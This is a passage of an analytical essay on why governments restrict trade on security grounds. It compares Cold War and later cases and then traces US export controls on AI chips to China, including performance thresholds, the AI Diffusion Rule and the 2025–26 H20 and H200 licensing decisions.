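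It is hard to tell how much CoCom's embargo weakened the Soviet Union, partly because Soviet planners made poor use of many computers they already had. *Trade in War* attributes the change in the two blocs' growth rates to the West's lead in computing, which the United States managed to keep from the Soviet Union, but adds that European states sold the Soviet Union computing technology over American objections. CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, but export controls continued. *Export Controls and Securitization of Economic Policy*, a comparison of the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, finds that the aims of these controls have since expanded from preventing weapons proliferation to economic security and technological supremacy.

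In the most famous breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad between 1982 and 1984. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controls. The exporters had described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. After an employee of a Japanese trading company exposed the sale, American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which would make its submarines harder for the US Navy to hear.

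Members of Congress responded in 1987 by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying most products from Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba. Japan prosecuted two managers, and both Japan and Norway tightened their export controls. The military harm was less certain than politicians implied, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

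The sale by Toshiba's subsidiary broke a rule that addressed a real externality, which largely explains why there was a penalty. The penalty's extension to the parent company needs more explanation. Toshiba sold laptops and memory chips, and Congress was angry about Japanese competition in both. But protectionism can't explain everything, because American manufacturers that relied on Toshiba components lobbied to soften the sanctions and won exemptions. Legislators had a military grievance and a trade grievance against the same company, and the military grievance made it easier to act on the trade one.

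### When the threat was an ally

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1985 the American industry filed an unfair trade complaint, and individual firms accused Japanese competitors of dumping. In the agreement that followed in September 1986, Japan promised to stop the dumping. In a side letter, it recognised the American industry's hope that foreign firms would gain a fifth of the Japanese market within five years. When Washington concluded that Japan wasn't complying, it put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

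The security claim came later, in February 1987, when the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, argued that the armed forces would soon depend on foreign suppliers for semiconductors. The board reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to win, that this technology relied on electronics, and that electronics relied on semiconductors. It argued that only firms producing chips in large volumes for ordinary customers could keep their technology up to date, and that American firms were losing that business. The board's argument applied even if Japan was not hostile, because Japan might one day be unavailable as a supplier or slow to share its best chips.

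Some measures followed the argument closely. The Defense Department began paying about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. Fujitsu abandoned its purchase of the chipmaker Fairchild after the Commerce and Defense secretaries opposed it, although Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled company. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

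The dates suggest that protection explains the trade agreement better, because the industry's complaint and the agreement both came before the board's report. The takeover rules and the military money for Sematech are closer to securitisation. Copeland's theory also helps explain them, since the board worried about future access to supplies. The theory of security externalities wrongly predicts that the United States would welcome Japan's growing wealth, because Japan was a treaty ally. After the agreement, memory prices rose, American computer makers complained, and South Korean firms entered the market. Foreign suppliers reached their target of a fifth of the Japanese market in late 1992. American chipmakers recovered their world lead soon afterwards, though mostly in processors rather than in memory chips, where the dispute had begun.

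In July 2019, Japan announced that exporters could no longer use bulk licences to sell South Korea hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimide, three materials used to make chips and display screens. They would need a separate licence for each contract. Japanese firms made most of the world's supply of these materials, so the change threatened Samsung and SK Hynix, which together dominated the memory chip market.

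The Japanese government justified its curbs on exports of materials to South Korea by saying that South Korea's own export controls were too weak and that trust had broken down. Months earlier, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had worked for them as forced labourers during the Second World War. Few observers thought the timing was a coincidence, and Japanese officials mentioned the dispute when they explained the loss of trust. The curbs never stopped production, as Korean firms found other suppliers or made some of the materials themselves, helped by government money. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, weeks after a new South Korean government proposed to pay the compensation through a Korean foundation.

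Japan's export curbs are almost a pure chokepoint case. Japan controlled a supply that its neighbour couldn't quickly replace, and it lifted the curbs once the political quarrel eased. China later found it had similar control over certain minerals. The Japanese government justified the curbs on security grounds, but it didn't ask anyone to accept that there was a threat to survival, and it imposed them by changing a licensing procedure.

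### Two controls that Washington took back

In the early 1990s American rules treated strong encryption software as a munition, like a tank. The stated reason was that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could use it to hide from American intelligence. Companies could export mass-market programs if they limited the secret key to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in about eight days using computers at his workplace.

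By then the groups hurt by the limits on encryption exports had organised. Software companies said that foreign customers would buy stronger encryption elsewhere, banks wanted secure payments, and civil liberties groups defended a mathematician who sued for the right to publish his code. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review.

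Encryption has perhaps the shortest conversion time of any good discussed here, since an army can use it the day it arrives. Under Grinberg's theory, it would therefore be among the last goods a state released. But the United States had no control over supply, because anyone with a mathematics textbook and a computer could write the software, so holding back American products did little to keep encryption from adversaries. Washington may also have been more willing to relax its controls because it could still get information from American internet companies, as Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect would suggest. The review requirement remained as routine paperwork after the argument about survival had ended.

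The United States at first loosened its export controls on commercial communications satellites. In 1996 Clinton moved the remaining controls to the Commerce Department, and American firms continued to launch their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. One of those rockets crashed that February with a satellite built by Loral, whose engineers took part in a review of the failure. Hughes, another manufacturer, had helped after an earlier accident. Critics argued that advice on making rockets more reliable would do the same for Chinese missiles.

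Congress passed a law in October 1998 that returned satellites to the munitions list. The law took effect two months before a House committee under Christopher Cox published the declassified report of its investigation in May 1999. The published findings therefore can't have persuaded legislators to tighten the rules, though people often name the report as the reason. The committee's hearings and the press stories around them may have done so.

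European manufacturers benefited. One of them sold China satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched them on its own rockets. American manufacturers lost sales and complained for years. In January 2013 Congress let the president move most satellites back to the civilian list, but it kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them on Chinese rockets.

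No single explanation covers the satellite case. Externalities explain the fear of missiles, but they don't explain why Congress also restricted the satellites, including sales to friendly countries, when the danger lay in the engineers' advice. Protectionism does not explain the case at all, because the policy hurt the American satellite industry. Securitisation better explains why one scandal led legislators to take control of a whole class of product away from the department that promoted trade.

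### Comparing the cases

The table lists these cases alongside the American oil embargo of 1941, Copeland's best-known example. *Trade in War* reports that Japan bought more than 80 per cent of its oil from the United States and had no other source. Copeland, in McAllister and colleagues, argues that Japan's leaders saw their country falling behind oil-rich rivals, tried three rounds of diplomacy, and chose war when Roosevelt would not relent. He believes Roosevelt knowingly accepted the risk of war because a resupplied Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union just when the Soviets were needed against Hitler.

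| Case | Rivalry | Speed of military use | Concentration of supply | Substitutes | Organised losers | Executive discretion | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1914–18 | War | Varied by product | Mixed | Neutral suppliers | Exporters, with little influence | High | Externalities, refined by conversion time |
| US oil to Japan, 1941 | High | Fast | Very high | Almost none | Few | High | Chokepoint for the embargo, trade expectations for the war |
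| CoCom, 1949–94 | High | Mostly slow | High if allies agreed | Some, through neutrals and allies | European exporters | Limited by allied vetoes | Externalities |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | High | Slow | A few makers | Some | American buyers of Toshiba parts | Low once Congress acted | Externalities for the rule, securitisation for the reach of the penalty |
| US and Japanese chips, 1980s | Commercial only | Slow | Rising in Japan | Korean chips, later | American computer makers | Moderate | Protection, then securitisation |
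| Encryption, 1990s | Diffuse | Immediate | Low | Many | Software firms and banks | High | None for the control; substitutes and lobbying for its end |
| Satellites, 1998–2013 | Growing | Slow and indirect | Moderate | European satellites | American makers | Low | Securitisation |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019–23 | Political only | Slow | Very high | Few at first | Japanese chemical firms | High | Chokepoint |

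Governments sometimes restrict trade on security grounds even without a military rivalry, as the two quarrels between allies show. Outside war, they don't always restrict goods that can quickly be put to military use. How long a control lasts seems to depend more on whether buyers have substitutes and whether those hurt by the control organise against it. Both conditions were present for encryption and satellites, but encryption firms got relief within a few years while satellite makers waited more than a decade. One plausible reason is that a president could relax the encryption rules alone but needed Congress to change the satellite law. However, the software industry was also much larger, and the satellite controls had a more definite adversary in China than the encryption controls did, so it is unclear from these two cases which difference mattered.

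Other comparisons in the table have the same weakness, because it has only eight cases and six conditions, several of which tend to occur together. The table probably also exaggerates how often governments see trade as a threat, since historians study the sales that caused scandals and ignore those that licensing officers approved without comment. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, makes the same objection to Copeland, whose 40 cases from 1790 to 1991 include only crises, wars and the periods before them. Copeland finds support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of these cases, but the sample leaves out calm relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, so the figure can't show how often leaders expected trade to collapse and stayed at peace.

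Grinberg's list of British bans partly avoids this problem because it follows hundreds of products through one war, most of them legal for months before Britain restricted them. But it leaves out products that Britain never banned. A fairer test of all the explanations would start with every dual-use good that a country exported to a rival in a given year, then record which ones the government later restricted and whether anyone had called them a threat beforehand.

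## How did AI chips come under security rules?

Until August 2022, American firms could sell their fastest AI chips to most customers in China without a licence. By January 2025, BIS had written a rule that let it regulate sales of such chips to almost every country. Officials published reasons for most of the steps in between, so readers can check who called the chips a threat, what they said was in danger, and whether the warning came before the restriction.

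### A new law and a telephone company

The legal authority for the controls came first, in August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. The previous export control statute had lapsed in 2001, and until the new Act, presidents had kept the rules in force by renewing a declared emergency. Legislators worried that Chinese companies were acquiring American know-how by means that the existing controls didn't cover. The Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon asked for comments on 14 broad candidates, including AI.

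Congress also declared in the Act that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. This made the technological lead itself something to protect under the law, four years before BIS wrote any rule about AI chips. The declaration was as much a reason to be cautious with export controls as to impose them, because an industry that loses foreign customers has less to spend on staying ahead.

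Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, was an early target. President Trump and his officials warned that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on Western telephone networks or shut them down, and pressed allied governments to keep it out of their networks. In May 2019 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign telecoms equipment, and BIS put Huawei on the Entity List the same week. Officially, BIS listed the company because prosecutors had charged it with evading sanctions on Iran. About a week later Trump called Huawei very dangerous and said it might be included in a trade deal.

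Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan until 2020, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice rewrote the foreign direct product rule. Factories using American equipment then needed a licence to supply Huawei. The company lost access to chips including its Ascend AI processors, although the public debate had been about telephone networks. The changes still targeted only one company, and BIS justified them by Huawei's conduct.

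### How the lead became the thing to protect

The defence bill of 2018 also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In March 2021 the commissioners told Congress and the White House that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. They wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by persuading Japan and the Netherlands to withhold advanced chipmaking machines from China.

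This was close to a textbook securitising move, but the commission could only make recommendations. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was receptive and spoke at its conference that July. In the text of his speech published by the White House (2021), he warned that long-term American leadership in technology "is not assured".

Sullivan went further in September 2022, in a speech to a private group that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This made the commission's own target, set eighteen months earlier, out of date.

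Officials who want to keep a fixed lead over a rival can allow sales of last year's product when this year's arrives, because the rival can improve as long as the leader does too. If they want the largest possible lead, a sale never becomes harmless. Sullivan also described export controls as a "strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries, which is a different purpose from keeping a particular component out of a particular weapon. His example was Russia, which he said had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

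The chip controls began before the speech. Three weeks earlier, on 26 August, the government had told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales in one quarter. Sullivan was therefore setting out a doctrine for an existing policy, to listeners who largely agreed with him.

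### From named customers to a whole country

On 7 October 2022, BIS turned the letters into a general rule, which also covered chipmaking machines. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its citizens. BIS put fast AI chips on the Commerce Control List, required a licence to send them to China, and told its officers to deny applications by default.

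BIS had previously dealt with such fears by restricting sales to specific customers, which it named on its Entity List. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including four that BIS had added in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were being used for work on nuclear explosives. Listing works if exporters can tell who the real customer is. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made this much harder. If any civilian buyer might be supplying the army, officials have to control the product rather than the customer.

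BIS used the same reasoning to restrict what Americans did as well as what they sold. They now needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they couldn't determine what the chips were for. But the new licence requirement for AI chips left a large gap if the aim was the greatest possible lead. It did not apply to deemed exports, so it didn't stop American firms from showing Chinese engineers in California how the chips worked.

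BIS also chose not to consult the public first. The 2018 Act requires notice and comment for controls on emerging and foundational technologies, and BIS wrote that it would not use that procedure because of the "urgent need" to counter China. One company later complained that BIS had seemed unprepared to explain its own rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

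### How a threat becomes a number

Officials argued that advanced AI models could improve weapons and military planning. Developers train these models on thousands of chips at once, and the speed of training depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange data. An exporter can't measure a chip's effect on the military balance but can work out both speeds from its data sheet, so the 2022 rule set a threshold for each. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds.

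Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The industry counts this step, called a multiply-accumulate, as two operations. The measure that BIS named total processing performance (TPP) in 2023 is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers it multiplies. The formula includes bit length because chips usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a raw count of operations would make the same chip look twice as fast at half the precision. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, the same as a chip that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several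 precisions, its highest score counts.

The 2022 limits were a TPP score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for links to other chips. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, on sale since 2020, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with each multiply-accumulate already counted as two operations. Multiplying 312 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,992, and the chip's links run at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have based the limits on the A100, since they match it so closely and nothing about weapons design changes at 4,800.

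Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as basically the same chips with slower links, although the H800 was also slower at some high-precision arithmetic used in scientific work. The H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. It needed no licence because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In effect, the rule set no limit on a chip's computing speed if its links were slow enough. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips were "nearly comparable" to controlled ones for training AI models.

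In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the test for links, as the National Law Review explains, and a TPP of 4,800 became enough to require a licence. But manufacturers could get around a limit on speed alone by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H800 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, and a buyer could wire the pieces together again. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so its density stays the same.

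The strictest 2023 controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lighter control covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could ship these to China after notifying BIS if officials raised no objection within 25 days. The table applies both sets of limits to four chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and 814 for the others.

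| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the threshold for the lighter control, and its density is below 3.2. Nvidia gave it fast links, which the rules no longer counted, and quicker access to memory than the H100 has. The thresholds had never included memory speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues also note, although it matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users' questions. Washington later required a licence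 for the H20 too, then changed course on selling it.

Each redesign drew a new response because manufacturers can work out from a published limit exactly how powerful a chip they may sell. Nvidia legally built chips up to the limit, and BIS called the result a workaround. Officials would have accepted chips just under the limit if they had feared only certain weapons that needed the fastest chips, but they objected to all such chips once they wanted the largest possible lead.

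Fixed limits also become stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the ratio between the best chip's speed and a fixed limit quadruples in under three years. They calculate that the best American chip of 2025 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip that Nvidia could have exported under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times under the tighter limits, which BIS kept in 2025. Both figures assume that the controls work and that no seller outside the controls offers a comparable chip.

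BIS's 2023 rule tightened the controls and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, because the agency had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It generally presumed approval for customers in those countries that weren't Chinese-owned. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) covered the fast memory that AI chips use.

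### A ration for most of the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists Japan, Germany and Taiwan as exempt, but not Poland or Portugal, both NATO members.

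Under the caps described in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials would have presumed approval for exports to a middle-tier country until its imports reached an allocation, and then refused further exports. BIS set the allocations in TPP, a measure first used to describe individual chips. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

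Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. In return, they would have to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Companies headquartered in the United States would have to keep at least half of their controlled chips there. BIS also restricted exports of the numerical weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models. In the same week, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip factories.

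No exporter had to comply with the caps. BIS had set 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the Diffusion Rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD had argued that the rule would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, and that the European Commission objected to the second-tier status of some EU members. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* says that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it issued a new rule on rented computing, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

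### What officials said they were protecting

| Step | Speaker | Referent object | Audience | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Members of Congress | Military strength and technological leadership | Both houses and the president | Permanent licensing law |
| Huawei, 2019–20 | Trump and his officials | Telephone networks and sanctions law | Allies and chip factories | Entity List and a wider foreign direct product rule |
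| AI commission, 2021 | Schmidt and his colleagues | The lead over China in AI and chips | Congress and the White House | Recommendations only |
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Sullivan | The largest possible lead | Technology policy circles, industry and allies | None directly |
| October 2022 rule | BIS | The military position of America and its allies, and human rights | Chip companies and allied governments | Licences for AI chips to China, presumed denied |
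| October 2023 revision | BIS | The same military position | The same, plus the newly covered countries | Lower limits and more countries |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Sullivan and the Commerce Department | American leadership in AI, and safety from misuse | Partner countries, cloud companies and the next administration | Caps for about 120 countries |

Officials first justified the rules as protecting the armed forces' position, and later as protecting the national lead in computing too, though the change was less tidy than the table suggests. Congress had already mentioned leadership in 2018, and BIS was still writing about weapons in 2025. The clearest change is in how officials used the idea of leadership. In 2023 BIS treated leadership mainly as a limit on what it could do, explaining that it had focused on a few cutting-edge technologies to avoid undercutting American firms.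 In January 2025 Sullivan, quoted in BIS's announcement, called it a national security responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership".

The threat also widened beyond hostile armies. One example in the Diffusion Rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is an AI model that helps people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Such people could be anywhere, which gave BIS a reason to control chips even in countries that posed no military threat.

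### Applying the four tests

Under Floyd's test, someone must have acted on an earlier threat claim and cited it as the reason. The October 2022 rule clearly meets this test. In April 2021, American intelligence agencies had warned that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and BIS quoted that warning when it issued the rule. The Huawei listing is a less convincing case because the warnings were about spying, while the official reason for the listing concerned Iran.

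Léonard's test requires a measure that is new to the issue in its setting. Senior officials hailed the October 2022 rule as a paradigm shift, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, but its methods had precedents. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and limited the speed of the computers that each could buy, though officials then raised the limits repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Both rules still pass the test, because refusing a commercial chip to nearly every customer in China was new, and so was rationing chips to friendly countries.

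Salter looks for new powers, including those that come from new readings of old law. Trump's emergency declaration over telecoms equipment meets this test directly. In 2022 BIS reinterpreted controls that Congress had authorised on Americans who assist foreign nuclear, missile and chemical weapons programmes, and applied them to Americans who help make any sufficiently advanced chip in China. It defended this in 2023 by citing a "significant possibility" that the work could involve such weapons.

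The founders' three-part test is harder to pass because it requires both a claim about survival and a breach of binding rules. Officials wrote about national security much more often than survival, although the two are closely linked where nuclear weapons are involved. The law allowed BIS to skip consultation, so skipping it was not a breach. International trade law generally forbids export bans but makes an exception for security. When China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation should not judge a security measure. Whether the United States broke a rule therefore depends on whether a state may decide for itself that the exception applies.

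The Diffusion Rule counts as a successful securitisation under Floyd's test, which doesn't require the audience's acceptance. But foreign governments and chip companies rejected the rule, and a new administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. It would count as a failed securitisation under a definition that requires acceptance, and that is probably the better description.

### Security or commerce?

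Officials argue that the same chip can run a chatbot or help design a missile, and that an exporter can't tell how a buyer will use it. They say that if they wait for proof of military use, the chips will already be in China. They can also point to restraint in the rules, since in 2023 BIS exempted most chips not meant for data centres, and it generally presumed approval for exports to destinations outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

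China's government says the real purpose of the American chip rules is to preserve American dominance in technology. Some of Washington's own statements support this. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore" AI and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The requirement that American cloud companies keep half their chips at home is also hard to explain as a precaution against the Chinese army, which is no more likely to obtain a chip from Norway than from Texas. The best security argument for the requirement is probably that Washington can protect data centres on its own soil and take control of them in a crisis.

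Ordinary protectionism is a poor explanation for these controls, as it is for most others, because they reduced Nvidia's sales in one of its largest markets, and Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft all criticised the Diffusion Rule. It seems more likely that officials wanted the United States to lead both militarily and economically, and saw little reason to separate the two goals. Sullivan linked them in 2022, when he called preserving America's technological edge both a domestic issue and a national security issue.

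A researcher could classify every official statement by the threat it names and compare the two administrations, but this would show how the public argument changed and not why. The 2018 Act authorises BIS to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, so the bureau's lawyers will cite those reasons whatever the officials privately want.

Officials have also used much the same language to justify opposite policies. When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would keep advanced AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it out of the hands of adversaries. A researcher classifying official statements would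 probably put both in the same category.

The chip deals that followed the withdrawal are more informative. According to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*, Nvidia and AMD announced major deals with Saudi Arabia within hours, during Trump's visit to the region. The deals could suggest a commercial motive, but a government worried about China might also want Saudi data centres to run on American chips before Huawei could supply them.

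## Why did Washington go on selling some AI chips to China?

Washington may have approved the Saudi deals to keep foreign customers on American chips, which would not contradict its controls on China. The sales to China are harder to explain. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of one chip to China, then allowed them, refused to allow sales of a second, and approved sales of a third that was far more powerful than the first.

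### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. The government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia had no other customers for the H20 and wrote down its inventory by $4.5 billion, according to Observer's *Trump Reverses China Chip Ban After Jensen Huang’s Quiet Diplomacy* (2025). The government also stopped sales of a similar AMD chip, the MI308.

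Three months later officials promised Nvidia and AMD their licences. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump the week before, and Washington and Beijing were in a trade truce. The United States was lifting controls on chip design software, and China was releasing more rare earths, minerals needed for many high-tech products. American negotiators had insisted throughout that the H20 was not up for discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that it had been, calling the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

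In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down. The deal raised legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reported that the two sides had still not finalised the deal that November.

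The same article reports that the White House refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a less powerful version of its newer Blackwell chips, to China. The administration had hinted that it might accept a Blackwell chip if Nvidia made it 30 to 50 per cent weaker. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. Trump reaffirmed the ban shortly after meeting Xi Jinping.

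In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, and that the government would collect a 25 per cent share. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. He argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*.

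### What the January 2026 rule requires

The government put the decision into regulations on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence to send an H200 to China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is weak enough and the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

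A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips, and the earlier thresholds did not include it.

By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). Its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it passes both tests. The B200, a full Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000, and its memory runs at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it fails both.

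| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Review of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denied |

AMD's MI325X comes within half a per cent of the TPP limit. BIS seems to have chosen which products to allow and then set the limit just above them, much as it apparently based the 2022 limits on the A100.

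A buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them, so the rule also caps the volume. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send China 500,000. The count includes shipments since the product first went on sale, so an older chip starts with a large allowance. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

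Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test a sample in the United States and confirm the chips' performance. Only exports from the United States get the milder review. Chips from Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan therefore have to go to the United States first, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The tariff is not in the rule itself, and charging it on imports avoids the ban on taxing exports.

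The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military or weapons use, describe how the buyer screens its own clients, and list any clients in China, Russia or six other places that will rent remote access to the chips. A cloud company must agree not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS permits it.

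These are probably the weakest conditions. A laboratory can measure a chip, but BIS relies on the company that wants the chips for much of what it learns about a data centre in China. In Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025), Benson, a technology policy analyst, says the bureau has 218 staff for around 30,000 licence applications. She adds that politicians were taking decisions that technical staff used to make.

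### Approvals and deliveries

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many licences BIS had granted. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes this as the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter.

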